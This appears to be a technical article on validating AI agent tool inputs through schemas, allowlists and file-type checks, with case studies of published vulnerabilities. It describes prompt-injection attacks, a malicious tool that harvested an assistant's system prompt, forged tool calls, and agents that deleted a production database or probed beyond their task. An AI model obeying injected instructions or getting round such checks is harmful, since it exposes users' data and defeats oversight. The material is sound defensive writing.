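# Input validation in AI agent tools: how type, content-type and allowlist checks refuse targets outside a tool's scope

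## Tool calls, scope and what an input check can prove

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that fetch a web page, read a file, query a database or scan a server. The model produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs the tool it names and returns the result. Input validation means testing data before a program acts on it, a practice decades older than language models. In an agent, ordinary code in the tool or the harness checks each request and refuses any that fall outside the tool's scope, the set of objects the tool is meant to act on. A tool for reading research papers can then refuse the address of a company's payroll page, whatever led the model to request it.

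Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for communication between language models and external systems. Any application that supports the standard can use the tools an MCP server offers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the standard's development kits. Early servers often did little checking. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, cites an analysis of public MCP servers from March 2025, when the standard was four months old. In that analysis, 30% of the tested implementations would fetch any address, and 43% had flaws that let text in an argument run as a system command.

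### One tool call

Suppose a research assistant has a tool named `fetch_paper`. It takes one argument, `url`, and is meant to fetch PDF papers from a single archive.

First, the harness collects the list of available tools. Under MCP, each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines the tool's arguments and their types (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The harness gives the model these entries along with the user's request. If the user wants a summary of a paper, the model emits a short structured message with the name `fetch_paper` and a value for `url`. The harness parses the message, finds the program of that name, may ask the user for approval, and passes the argument to the program. The program runs and its output is added to the conversation, where the model continues.

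Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the same loop for the Claude models. Each request includes an identifier, which the result repeats so that the model can match the two. When a program fails, the harness can set an error flag and explain the failure in the result. It can report a refusal the same way.

A model's tool call has no effect until a program acts on it, so the input should be checked before then. Who can add that check depends on where the tool's code runs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. A developer who uses a server tool relies largely on Anthropic's checks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says that servers must validate all tool inputs and that clients should show those inputs to the user before sending them.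 Each tool's author still has to decide which inputs are valid.

### Three checks for fetch_paper

The author of `fetch_paper` has three obvious things to test:

```python
def fetch_paper(url):
    address = parse_web_address(url)
    if address is None:                              # 1. a web address?
        return refuse("url must be a web address")
    if address.host not in {"papers.example"}:       # 2. host on the list?
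        return refuse("host is not on the list")
    response = download(address)
    if response.content_type != "application/pdf":   # 3. a PDF?
        return refuse("response is not a PDF")
    return response.body
```

The first check lets through every page on the web. The second compares the host, the part of the address that names the server, with a list that has one entry. The third reads the content type, a label by which the sending server declares what kind of data it is sending. (A stricter version would look at the file signature, the characteristic bytes of the format.)

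The third check runs after the download, too late to stop the request from being used for exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. A web address can carry data in the part after the host, and the server that receives the request can keep it. With the third check alone, the tool could send a customer's details to a stranger's server even if it then refused the page that came back.

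The receiver can also be the tool itself. Beretta, Carlock and Pease built a tool for formatting Python code with an extra text argument, `context`, and a description that asked for the whole conversation. GitHub's Copilot filled the argument with part of its system prompt, a list of its tools and details of the user's files. Every value had the right type. A check inside the tool would not have helped because the tool's author was the one collecting the data, so only the client could have stopped the call.

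### Soundness and completeness

Let *S* be the scope of a tool and *A* the set of inputs that its check accepts. The check is sound if it accepts nothing outside the scope (*A* ⊆ *S*) and complete if it refuses nothing inside the scope (*S* ⊆ *A*). Neither property alone makes a check useful, since a check that refuses every input is sound and one that accepts every input is complete.

Each of the three checks on `fetch_paper` is complete, at least while the archive keeps its papers on one host and labels them properly, but none is sound. The host check accepts the archive's login page, and the PDF check accepts any PDF from any host. An input has to pass all three checks, so the tool accepts only the intersection *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *A*₃, which is much smaller than any of the three sets. An intersection of complete checks is always complete, and it can be sound even when none of the individual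 checks is.

The check still falls a little short here. If the archive also publishes its licence forms as PDFs, the tool will fetch those even though they aren't papers. The tool's developer can accept that, or narrow the check to the part of the site that holds papers. Completeness is fragile too. If the archive moves half its files to a second host, the tool will refuse legitimate papers until someone updates the list. Such refusals are a real drawback. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which describes a system that turns written instructions for agents into executable rules, identifies the friction of enforcement as a critical challenge in field testing.

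The host list is an allowlist, so the tool accepts the objects on it and refuses everything else. A denylist *D* lists the forbidden objects instead, and the check accepts *U* \ *D*, where *U* is the set of all possible inputs. This check is sound only if *D* contains every object outside the scope. For `fetch_paper`, that would mean listing the entire web apart from one archive's papers. Missing entries are also easier to detect in an allowlist, because a user who cannot get a paper complains. If a denylist lacks an entry, the tool accepts an input it should refuse, and quite possibly nobody notices.

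NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of attacks on AI agents by the company's own testers. It recommends a network allowlist that blocks all outgoing traffic except to the few destinations the work requires. The testers thought less of command allowlists, because an entry such as a package installer runs whatever code the package contains. An allowlist is sound only if everything its entries can do is within the tool's scope.

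Code gives the same answer every time, but that answer can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which discusses a system of declarative rules for tool calls, says that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends that people who did not write the rules devise some of the test scenarios.

### The description and the object

Each check on `fetch_paper` tests a description, either the `url` string, which describes a location, or the content type, which describes a document. But the tool acts on the server that responds and the bytes that arrive. A check on a description proves something about the action only if the description and the action concern the same object at the moment of use.

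The host check can correctly approve the archive's address and the document can still come from somewhere else. The archive's server may answer with a redirect, an instruction to look at a different address, and many download functions follow redirects automatically. To fix this, the tool's author has to make the tool repeat the host check on each new address before following it.

A target can also change after a tool has checked it. A file tool may approve a path and open it a moment later, after another program has put a different file there. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

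A format check on an identifier shows only that the string has the right shape, not that the caller may use what it identifies. For example, a web shop's server might create a basket, return an identifier for it, and expect the model to supply that identifier in later calls. The Model Context Protocol describes such a handle as "a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call that the caller has the right to use that basket.

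### An instruction and a refusal

A developer could replace all this code with one sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, telling the agent to fetch papers only from the archive. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. She opens with a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She contrasts such requests with hard enforcement, in which deterministic code intercepts the action and grants or denies it.

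A refusal in code stops a bad call after the model has emitted it, whereas an instruction only changes how likely the model is to emit one. How much this difference matters depends on why the call was bad.

Some bad calls are mistakes, such as a garbled address or the wrong record. Clear instructions help, and so does a refusal that gives its reason. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal for the Model Context Protocol, argues that models can correct an invalid input themselves if they can see what was wrong with it. The protocol's 2026 specification takes the same approach, giving the example of a flight tool that rejects a departure date in the past and states the current date. According to Anthropic, Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. Checks can also raise an agent's success rate. *Reason Less, Verify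 More* (2026) describes small Python tests that check tool arguments and the state of a database, and block forbidden changes before they happen. Agents completed more tasks with these tests on the benchmark used in the paper, because the blocked changes would have silently and irrecoverably corrupted the data.

In prompt injection, by contrast, the model reads text in a web page, an email or a document and follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email that causes a mailbox agent to download malware. David C argues that prompt injection works because models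 predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an outsider can get them to use privileges the outsider lacks, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

The developer's instruction in the system prompt therefore competes with the attacker's instruction in the same stream of text. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that, with a fixed set of attack prompts, OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini issued the tool call in 96% of 200 trials under a permissive system prompt and in 40.5% under a restrictive one. The user's request changed along with the system prompt, so the instruction may not account for the whole drop, and with newly written attack prompts the rate was zero under both. Still, a rule that fails in two out of five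 trials is not a barrier. Filtering the incoming text for known attack phrases doesn't solve the problem, because such a filter is a denylist over language and, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase endlessly.

A rule in code sits outside the text the model reads, so injected text cannot change it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes enforcement that fails closed, which means that an error in the checking software itself blocks the action. An attacker can still influence which accepted input the agent uses, for example by injecting text that makes it fetch the wrong paper from an allowed archive.

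The remaining cause is a model that pursues its task beyond what anyone authorised. Baracaldo describes models that try to finish a job by any means, and cites work in which a missing file or page was enough to start an agent on unauthorised reconnaissance. This can happen without an attacker, and even when the prompt states the rule. The code still refuses the call, but such a model treats the refusal as another obstacle and may try any other tools it has. An error message that names the permitted host helps a model correct a mistake, but it also shows a model trying to get around the check what will pass. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. The same log would also show repeated attempts by a model acting without an attacker.

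### Four questions about a check

Unsound checks are often disclosed as published vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability normally receives a CVE number, consisting of a year and a serial number, in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. For instance, CVE-2025-6514 identifies a flaw in the program mcp-remote. Beretta and colleagues report that this flaw allowed a malicious MCP server to run arbitrary code on the machines that connected to it. Many entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counted as critical. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm could follow, but not whether anyone has used it.

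Four questions help to explain why a check held or failed. What does the code check? Who supplies the evidence? When does the check run, relative to the action? And what other routes lead to the same target? For `fetch_paper` the first three have these answers:

| Check | What the code reads | Who supplies it | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | The string in `url` | The model | Before the request |
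| Host on the list | The host in that string | The model; the developer supplies the list | Before the request |
| PDF | The content type of the response | The remote server | After the request, before the model sees the document |

An allowlist can check a host name even if the model copied it from an attacker's text, because the tool connects to whatever host the string names. If that host isn't on the list, the check refuses the request. This works as long as the checking code and the downloading code read the string the same way. A content-type check is weaker evidence of what a file contains, because a server can label anything application/pdf.

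The fourth question concerns the whole agent. If `fetch_paper` accepts the set *A* and a second tool can reach the set *B*, the agent can reach *A* ∪ *B*, which lies within the scope only if both sets do. If the same agent also has a command line with open network access, it can download any page, however strict the checks in `fetch_paper` are, unless a sandbox (a closed environment around the program) blocks the connection. On some agents that NVIDIA's testers attacked, network controls stopped them from sending stolen passwords and keys out directly, so they used another route and got the agent to reveal several of these secrets in the chat window.

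## Type checks on tool arguments

The simplest check on `fetch_paper` tests whether `url` has the form of a web address. Developers usually describe a tool's arguments in a schema rather than write such checks by hand, and a general-purpose program called a validator compares each call with the schema. The schema is usually written in JSON Schema, a language for specifying which fields a piece of JSON may contain and what values they may hold. JSON is a text format made of named fields and their values. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) loosened its rules for tool schemas to allow any keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema.

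### A schema for fetch_paper

Suppose the developer adds two optional arguments, a limit on the number of pages and a choice between the full text and the abstract:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "url":       {"type": "string", "pattern": "^https://\\S+$"},
    "max_pages": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50},
    "part":      {"type": "string", "enum": ["full_text", "abstract"]}
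  },
  "required": ["url"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* defines the main keywords. `properties` maps each field to its type, `required` lists the fields the model must include, and setting `additionalProperties` to false rules out all others, which a validator would otherwise accept. The `pattern` here matches any string that begins with `https://` and contains no spaces.

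Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, describe a validator for schemas of this kind. Gecko is a simulated environment in which a model can rehearse its tool calls before any real tool runs. The validator confirms that the named tool exists and then applies six kinds of rule, which would work like this for `fetch_paper`:

| Rule | Keyword | Example of a refused call |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | `required` | No `url` at all |
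| Unknown fields | `additionalProperties` | An extra field named `headers` |
| Types | `type` | `"max_pages": "ten"` |
| Numeric bounds | `minimum`, `maximum` | `"max_pages": 5000` |
| Enumerations | `enum` | `"part": "licence"` |
| String patterns | `pattern` | `"url": "the payroll page"` |

Now take the arguments of two calls:

```json
{"url": "https://papers.example/1234.pdf", "max_pages": "ten"}
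{"url": "https://payroll.example/salaries", "max_pages": 10}
```

The validator refuses the first call because `"ten"` is a string, even though the tool is meant to fetch that paper. It accepts the second call, which leads to a payroll page, because it checks only the form of the web address and not where it leads.

Gecko has a second stage for errors of meaning, in which a helper model checks whether each value makes sense given the tool's description and the user's task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a stock-price tool that takes a ticker symbol such as AAPL. "Apple Inc." passes the type rule because it is a string, but the tool can't use it. In a test on a public set of tool-calling tasks, Gecko caught every structural error and passed every correct call, but it caught only 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning, depending on the helper model.

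Those were ordinary mistakes, so the figures are weak evidence about deliberate attacks. The helper is also instructed to accept an argument when it is uncertain. That default suits a system meant to help a model finish its task, but not a security barrier. The helper is itself a language model, so injected text might influence it.

### Values the developer chooses

A type check can enforce scope if the developer decides what the permitted values refer to. Suppose a reading group is working through three papers. The developer can replace the `url` field with `paper`, an enumeration of three names, and keep a table in the tool's code that maps each name to an address. The model can then pick a paper but cannot supply an address. The check is sound if all three papers are in scope.

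A schema can't practically list a million papers, so for a large archive the developer can use opaque identifiers, which are strings with no meaning outside the server that issued them. A search tool returns an identifier for each paper it finds, and the server stores the matching address. The schema can test only the identifier's format, so `fetch_paper` looks up each identifier it receives and refuses any it doesn't recognise. This check is sound as long as the search tool issues identifiers only for papers in scope. Model Context Protocol warns that identifiers with internal structure encourage guessing. For servers that do not authenticate their callers, it recommends long random identifiers that expire.

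Free text is harder to check. A beginner's example in the Model Context Protocol documentation has a weather tool that takes a state as a string of at most two characters. The software refuses "California" before the tool's code runs, and the model receives a message that the value is too long. The length limit would still accept "ZZ", which an enumeration of the real state codes would refuse.

A denylist of dangerous characters or words is weaker still. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, used one in a function that installs software packages for agents. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) reports that the list was incomplete, so specially written package names could reach a system command. In a later bulletin on the same function, AWS (2026) advises developers who cannot upgrade not to pass it model-generated input. Those who must accept package names from a model should use the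 strict naming rules of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, as an allowlist.

Each extra field also gives the model, and anyone who can influence it, another way to change what the tool does. Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, has an `http_request` tool that can attach a secret credential to requests for approved hosts. Its schema also let the model set `proxies`, the intermediate servers that a request passes through. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), injected text could make the model name an attacker's proxy. The request's address still passed the host check, and the proxy received the credential in readable form. AWS fixed the tool in version 0.8.2 and recommended that users who could not yet upgrade configure any proxies outside the tool, where the model cannot change them.

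### Constrained output

Model providers can also prevent malformed calls as the model writes them. A model writes in tokens, short pieces of text, and picks each one from a set of candidates. With constrained output, often called strict function calling, the provider's software removes every candidate that would break the schema before the model picks. If the schema requires an integer for `max_pages`, the model can write a digit after `"max_pages":` but not a quotation mark, so it cannot write `"ten"`.

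OpenAI introduced a mode of this kind in August 2024. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it supported only a subset of JSON Schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a number of passengers. Claude might send `"two"` or `"2"` without strict mode, but with it the tool always receives the number `2`. Anthropic says this removes the need to validate and retry calls.

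That claim is reasonable for types, but it does not extend to scope. In strict mode the model can still write the payroll address, because the address fits the schema. It can also break some of the schema's own rules. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that most helpers in the company's development kits remove numeric bounds and length limits from a schema before sending it, and add them to the field's description instead. Some helpers then check the response against the original schema, and others don't. If nothing checks the response, the 50-page limit is only an instruction to the model.

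The provider's checks can also depend on a setting. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* describes a streaming option that passes on arguments while the model is still writing them, and warns that invalid or incomplete JSON may arrive. With standard streaming, the service validates each value before sending it. The tool receives only the finished call, without the settings that produced it, so it needs to run the validator itself. This takes little extra work because the schema already exists.

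### How a refusal reaches the model

MCP requires servers to validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. It recommends measures for clients, such as asking the user to confirm sensitive operations and checking a tool's results against a schema if the tool declares one for them.

A server can report a failed call in two ways. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for example because it named an unknown tool. Clients may pass such errors to the model but don't have to. A tool execution error comes back as an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true, and clients should show it to the model. An invalid argument belongs in this category, so `fetch_paper` could answer the call with `"ten"` like this:

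```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "max_pages must be a whole number from 1 to 50."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

Older versions of the Model Context Protocol specification ambiguously classed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as execution errors. Many servers returned protocol errors, which did not reach the model. The proposal that resolved this ambiguity describes the effect on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When a user gave only a day and a month, Cursor typically sent a flight tool a date in 2024, then repeated the same call three times because the model never received an explanation of the error. JSON Schema could not have caught this error because it can specify the format of a date but cannot require the date to be in the future. The tool's own code has to check that and explain the refusal.

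Gecko's helper model is instructed to name the invalid argument and explain why it is invalid, but never to suggest a correct value. This slows correction but reveals less about which values will pass.

*Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals to help a model choose among similar tools. The system splits a long list of tools into groups and has the model propose a call for each group. A validator then checks the tool's name, the argument names and the data types in each call. The model makes its final choice only from the tools whose proposed calls passed. The validator has no rule about which targets are allowed.

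### Who validates

A call passes through the provider's service and the harness before it reaches the tool, and the developers of each may assume that someone else has checked it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight coding agents and found this problem with a basic check, whether the tool named in a call is one the agent has declared. The services of OpenAI, Google and xAI made this check, but Anthropic's did not, so an agent that relied on Anthropic's service for it could receive a call to a tool it had not declared. Some agents with their own format for tool calls did not check either, and one ran a file-writing tool even in read-only mode. Lee and colleagues blame the lack of a standard that assigns responsibility for the check, and recommend that agents always make it themselves.

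The finding is now partly out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* announced strict tool use as a public beta with guaranteed validation of tool names and inputs. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the name in strict mode always belongs to a tool the developer provided or to one of Anthropic's own server tools. But developers have to switch strict mode on for each tool, and it is unclear whether Anthropic now checks names in ordinary calls as well. An agent's developer can check the name with one line of code that looks it up in the list of available tools. That list should contain only currently permitted tools, so that it excludes any tool disabled in read-only mode.

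### Well-formed calls that no model made

In August 2026 two security researchers, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, disclosed a more basic problem in agent software from AWS, Google and the web-hosting company Vercel. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) reports that the affected programs ran anything that looked like a tool call, without checking that a model had produced it. In several cases the model never ran, so the system prompt and the model's safeguards had no effect.

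The AWS flaw, CVE-2026-18830, was in AgentCore, a managed service that runs the harness for its customers. Normally a customer's program sends a conversation and the model decides whether to call a tool. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that if the last message already contained a tool call, the service could run that tool without the model deciding to call it. An attacker needed an account with access to the service and could reach only the tools configured on that harness. The flaw has a severity score of 8.6.

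AWS repaired the service by 31 July. The service now inspects the last message of each request and rejects any tool call the caller has put there, before the message reaches the code that runs tools. This input check on the conversation itself works because a caller has no legitimate reason to put a tool call there.

On 5 August, The Hacker News found a similar shortcut still in the main code of the Python version of Strands Agents. A proposal from April to remove it had failed, and the researchers report that AWS considers the matter the customer's responsibility. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* tells developers to build the message history from their own application, never from input that a caller can shape. If they must accept outside history, they should delete tool calls from the end until the last message contains none, because removing one message can expose another call.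 Forged tool results earlier in the history can still mislead the model. The shortcut is dangerous only in applications that let outsiders write to the history, but each developer has to know about the risk and guard against it.

Google's Agent Development Kit can hold a sensitive tool call until a person confirms it. An attacker who could write to the session's history could forge the confirmation, because the software did not compare the approved tool and arguments with the original call. This flaw, CVE-2026-18236, has a severity score of 9.3. Google added the comparison in version 2.5.0. The same release stopped the software from running tool calls found in user messages, which had been possible in an optional mode for resuming interrupted sessions.

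To exploit Vercel's flaw, an attacker needed malicious code already running inside the agent's sandbox. A relay program passed requests from the sandbox to tools outside it and trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. The repaired relay accepts a request only if it matches a one-time authorisation for the exact tool and input that the software observed the model requesting. The advisories for the three companies' flaws don't address whether anyone had used them in an attack.

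A schema would not have stopped these calls, since a forged call can have all the right fields and types. Constrained output would not have helped either, because it applies only when a model generates the call. A scope check inside the tool still works, since it runs on every call, whoever wrote it. `fetch_paper` with its host list would refuse a forged request for the payroll page just as it refuses one from a model. It would still carry out a forged request for a paper in the archive, because the host list does not restrict who can call the tool.

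## Checking that a file or web response is of the expected type

The host list in `fetch_paper` limits where the tool goes, and the remaining check limits what it brings back. A tool that accepts uploads or reads files from a disk also has to tell whether some bytes really are a PDF. Its developer can use four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the code reads | Who controls it | When a web tool has it |
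|---|---|---|---|
| File name extension | The end of the name, such as `.pdf` | Whoever names the file or writes the address | Before the request |
| Declared content type | A label such as `application/pdf` | The remote server or, for an upload, the sender | After the request, before the file |
| File signature | The first few bytes | Whoever made the file | When the first bytes arrive |
| Full parse | Every byte, against the rules of the format | Whoever made the file, within those rules | When the last byte arrives |

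Each check in the table takes more effort to fool than the one above it. An attacker can get a script past an extension check by renaming it to look like a PDF, but must build a working PDF to get past a full parse. All four checks accept a real PDF, even if an attacker sent it.

### Extensions and declared types

A file's extension does not prove its type, because renaming a file does not change its contents. Extensions are even less reliable on the web, where a server can return any content in response to a request for `1234.pdf`. WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*, a browser standard from a group made up of Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft, ignores extensions for anything fetched over HTTP because they are unreliable and easy to fake.

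An extension check works when whoever requests a file cannot rename it. claude-faf-mcp is an MCP server that gives agents access to context files with the extensions `.faf` and `.fafm`, but earlier versions would read other files too. SecureLayer7 (2026) describes the fix in version 5.7.2, in which a central guard checks the path before any tool's code runs. The guard confines the server to permitted folders, and the context-file tools also refuse any name without one of the two extensions. They would therefore refuse a password file in the project folder, since the model cannot change the file's name by requesting it. If the same agent had a tool that copied or renamed files, it could first give the password file a permitted name.

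A server declares a document's content type in the Content-Type header of its HTTP response, which it sends before the document itself. According to WHATWG, many servers send a label that doesn't match the contents. Such mistakes can make `fetch_paper` miss papers it should accept, since a badly configured archive might label its papers as unspecified binary data and the tool would refuse them.

The person uploading a file supplies its Content-Type header. For this reason, the *File Upload Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for web developers, advises against trusting the header and treats it as a quick check for honest mistakes. SEI's *IDS56-J. Prevent arbitrary file upload*, a coding rule for Java programs, warns that an application that restricts only this header may still accept executable files.

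`Application/PDF; version=1.7` and `application/pdf` name the same type, so browsers following the WHATWG standard convert the type to lower case and ignore everything after the semicolon when they compare labels. If a response has several Content-Type headers, they use the last one, so a tool that reads the first would be checking a label that browsers ignore.

### Signatures

These are the opening bytes of four files, in hexadecimal notation and as text:

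```
25 50 44 46 2D 31 2E 37       %PDF-1.7     a PDF
3C 21 44 4F 43 54 59 50 45    <!DOCTYPE    a web page
50 4B 03 04                   PK..         a Word document (.docx)
50 4B 03 04                   PK..         a Java archive (.jar)
```

A PDF begins with `%PDF-`, so `fetch_paper` can read the first five bytes and refuse the web page, whatever its label. The last two files begin identically because both are ZIP archives, so the ZIP signature cannot distinguish the document from the program. A tool for Word documents has to open the archive and look for the parts that Word requires, such as `word/document.xml`.

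A matching signature is also weak evidence of a file's format. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) call signature rules necessary but not sufficient. All Windows program files start with the letters MZ, they note, but a text file might too. Anyone can also type `%PDF-` at the top of a text file.

Plain text and source code have no signature. The `file` command, the standard type detector on Unix systems, recognises programming languages by searching for typical patterns. Fratantonio and colleagues gave `file` a line of JavaScript, which it identified as plain text until they removed the spaces around an equals sign. A developer who permits text files should therefore expect to receive scripts as well and make sure that nothing runs them.

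### Full parsing and files in two formats

A strict parser reads the whole file and refuses it if any part breaks the rules of the format. In a PDF, for example, a table gives the position of each object in the file, and a strict parser checks that the objects are at those positions. Ordinary PDF readers try to repair a damaged file instead. A strict parser also refuses a few legitimate papers, because the software that produced them writes slightly faulty PDFs.

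The last check in `fetch_paper` could combine three kinds of evidence:

```python
def read_pdf(response):
    if main_type(response.content_type) != "application/pdf":
        return refuse("response is not labelled as a PDF")
    data = response.read(MAX_SIZE)
    if not data.startswith(b"%PDF-"):
        return refuse("response does not begin like a PDF")
    document = strict_pdf_parser(data)
    if document is None:
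        return refuse("response is not a valid PDF")
    return document.text
```

The quick tests run first, so the parser receives only files that at least resemble PDFs. It still has to process hostile files before they are identified as hostile, and a bug in the parser could let such a file take over the program. The developer can limit the damage by running the parser in a sandbox. OWASP also recommends limiting file size. Here, a file over the limit arrives truncated, and the strict parser rejects it.

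A successful parse shows that a file is a PDF, but the file may also be valid in other formats. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) deals with such files, which are called polyglots. They can exist because programs look for different formats in different places. An image viewer reads from the beginning and stops when the picture is complete. A ZIP program usually starts from a directory at the end, and many ZIP programs tolerate unrelated data before the archive, so a picture followed by an archive can open in both.

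Attackers use polyglot files to get past scanners. A malware detection system often identifies a file's format and sends it to a specialised detector, so a polyglot may go to the image detector while the archive inside it goes unexamined. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* documents 30 samples from real use and 15 attack chains that relied on polyglots, including chains used by two well-known hacking groups. Existing detection tools, even those designed for polyglots, did not reliably find the samples.

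A strict parser can block some polyglots by refusing data after the end of a document. Others have their second format in comments or in unused space that the first format allows. `read_pdf` avoids the problem by returning only the text that the parser extracted, so later programs never receive the original bytes and can't open them as an archive.

### When the receiver guesses

Because so many labels were wrong, browsers began guessing a response's type from its contents, which is called content sniffing. Browser makers copied one another's guessing rules imperfectly, so one browser could treat a file as an image while another treated it as a web page.

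The danger is greatest on an honest site that publishes its users' files. If the site accepts a picture from a stranger and labels it as an image, but a visitor's browser decides that it is a web page, the browser runs any script inside with the site's privileges and may expose the visitor's login. The WHATWG standard grew out of research by Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song, who published *Secure Content Sniffing for Web Browsers* in 2009. The paper's subtitle, *How to Stop Papers from Reviewing Themselves*, refers to an attack in which a reviewer's browser treats a conference submission as a web page and runs a script that submits a glowing review of it.

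The standard restricts the guessing. A browser that follows it reads about the first 1,445 bytes of a response and compares them with a table of signatures, but how far it may depart from the label depends on the label:

- If the server declares HTML or XML, the browser keeps that type.
- If it declares an image type, the browser may switch to another image type but never to a web page.
- If it declares no type, the browser looks for the signatures of web pages, PDFs, images and other formats. A server can set a "no-sniff" flag, which stops the browser from guessing types that can contain scripts, PDF among them.

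The standard treats a response labelled `application/pdf` as a PDF without checking its bytes. Its rules are designed to choose how to display a response, not to verify it, so a tool that uses a library built on them still has to check for the PDF signature itself.

A tool can also introduce sniffing by accident. Suppose `fetch_paper` checked the label and then passed the document to a general-purpose converter that infers the format from the bytes. A ZIP archive labelled as a PDF would pass the check, and the converter would unpack it. Calling a PDF parser directly, as `read_pdf` does, avoids this because the format is fixed in advance.

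### Flowise and the sender's label

Flowise is a program for building chatbots and agents by connecting blocks on a screen. It lets visitors attach files to a chat. Three vulnerabilities published between October 2025 and April 2026 concerned its checks on which files to accept.

NVD's *CVE-2025-61687* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the earliest case. Version 3.0.7 of the affected software did not check the extension, declared type or contents of uploaded files, so a logged-in user could store a script on the server. The script would not run by itself, but an administrator's mistake or a second flaw could cause it to run. GitLab lists version 3.0.8 as the fixed version.

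OSV's *GHSA-j8g8-j7fc-43v6* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a later version that did have an allowlist of types. This flaw is CVE-2026-30821, with a severity score of 8.2. Reduced to its core, the check looked like this:

```javascript
if (!allowedFileTypes.includes(file.mimetype)) {
    // refuse the upload
}
```

`file.mimetype` holds the MIME type (another name for content type) that the sender declared for the file. The server compared this label with the list but did not check the file's contents. Anyone could send a script named `shell.js`, declare it to be a PDF and have the server store it. The code then passed the false label and the original name to the storage function.

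The code also checked the file's label only after the upload library had written the file to a folder or to cloud storage. Anyone on the internet could reach this weak check, because the upload address was on a separate allowlist of addresses that Flowise left open to callers without a login.

Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.0.13. According to the advisory, the root cause was that Flowise did not compare the file's label with its extension or contents. Checking the first five bytes would have exposed the script, since it did not start with `%PDF-`. The same script labelled as plain text would have been harder to reject where plain text was an allowed type. OWASP recommends that the application generate a new name for every uploaded file, which at least keeps the sender from choosing an extension that a web server might execute.

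The April flaw, CVE-2026-41269, was in how the server handled changes to the allowlist. OSV's *GHSA-rh7v-6w34-w2rr* (2026) explains that the settings page did not offer JavaScript as a permitted type, but the server accepted it if a logged-in user sent the changed settings directly. The user could then upload scripts with their correct label. OSV describes this as a way around the fix for the 2025 flaw. Version 3.1.0 fixed the April flaw. When users can edit an allowlist, the server needs to check their changes against a fixed set of types that an administrator could permit.

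LoLLMS, a web interface for language models, had the same flaw as Flowise. aydinnyunus (2026) reports that its chat upload, meant only for images, relied on the sender's label for the file type (CVE-2026-5728). The immediate harm was modest. An attacker with an account could fill the disk with arbitrary files, which the server's records would list as images. The risk would grow if LoLLMS later added a feature that previewed, converted or ran stored attachments.

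### n8n and the choice of parser

n8n is a platform for automating office work by linking applications and AI agents. Attias (2026), in *Ni8mare*, describes a flaw there, CVE-2026-21858, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. He is a researcher at the security company Cyera, which estimates that the flaw affected 100,000 servers. In this case the missing step was a check on the declared type.

When someone submits a form, n8n reads the request's Content-Type header to choose between two parsers. A request labelled as a file upload goes to an upload parser, which saves each file under a random temporary name and stores its location in a shared record. Any other request goes to a general parser, which fills the same record with whatever data the sender included.

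n8n's code for chat uploads checked the declared content type before using the file record, but its code for forms did not. An attacker could therefore declare a different type and write the record themselves, including the location of the supposed upload, and n8n would copy the server's own file from that location into the workflow. If the workflow fed a searchable knowledge base, the attacker could then ask its chatbot what the file contained. Attias found that on locally installed servers this gave access to everything needed to log in as an administrator and run commands.

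The Flowise case shows that a sender's content-type label does not prove what a file contains. n8n's form code still needed to check the label, because n8n had already used it to choose a parser. The label therefore showed which parser had run, and so whether n8n or the sender had written the record. A safer design would store the upload parser's records where the general parser cannot write.

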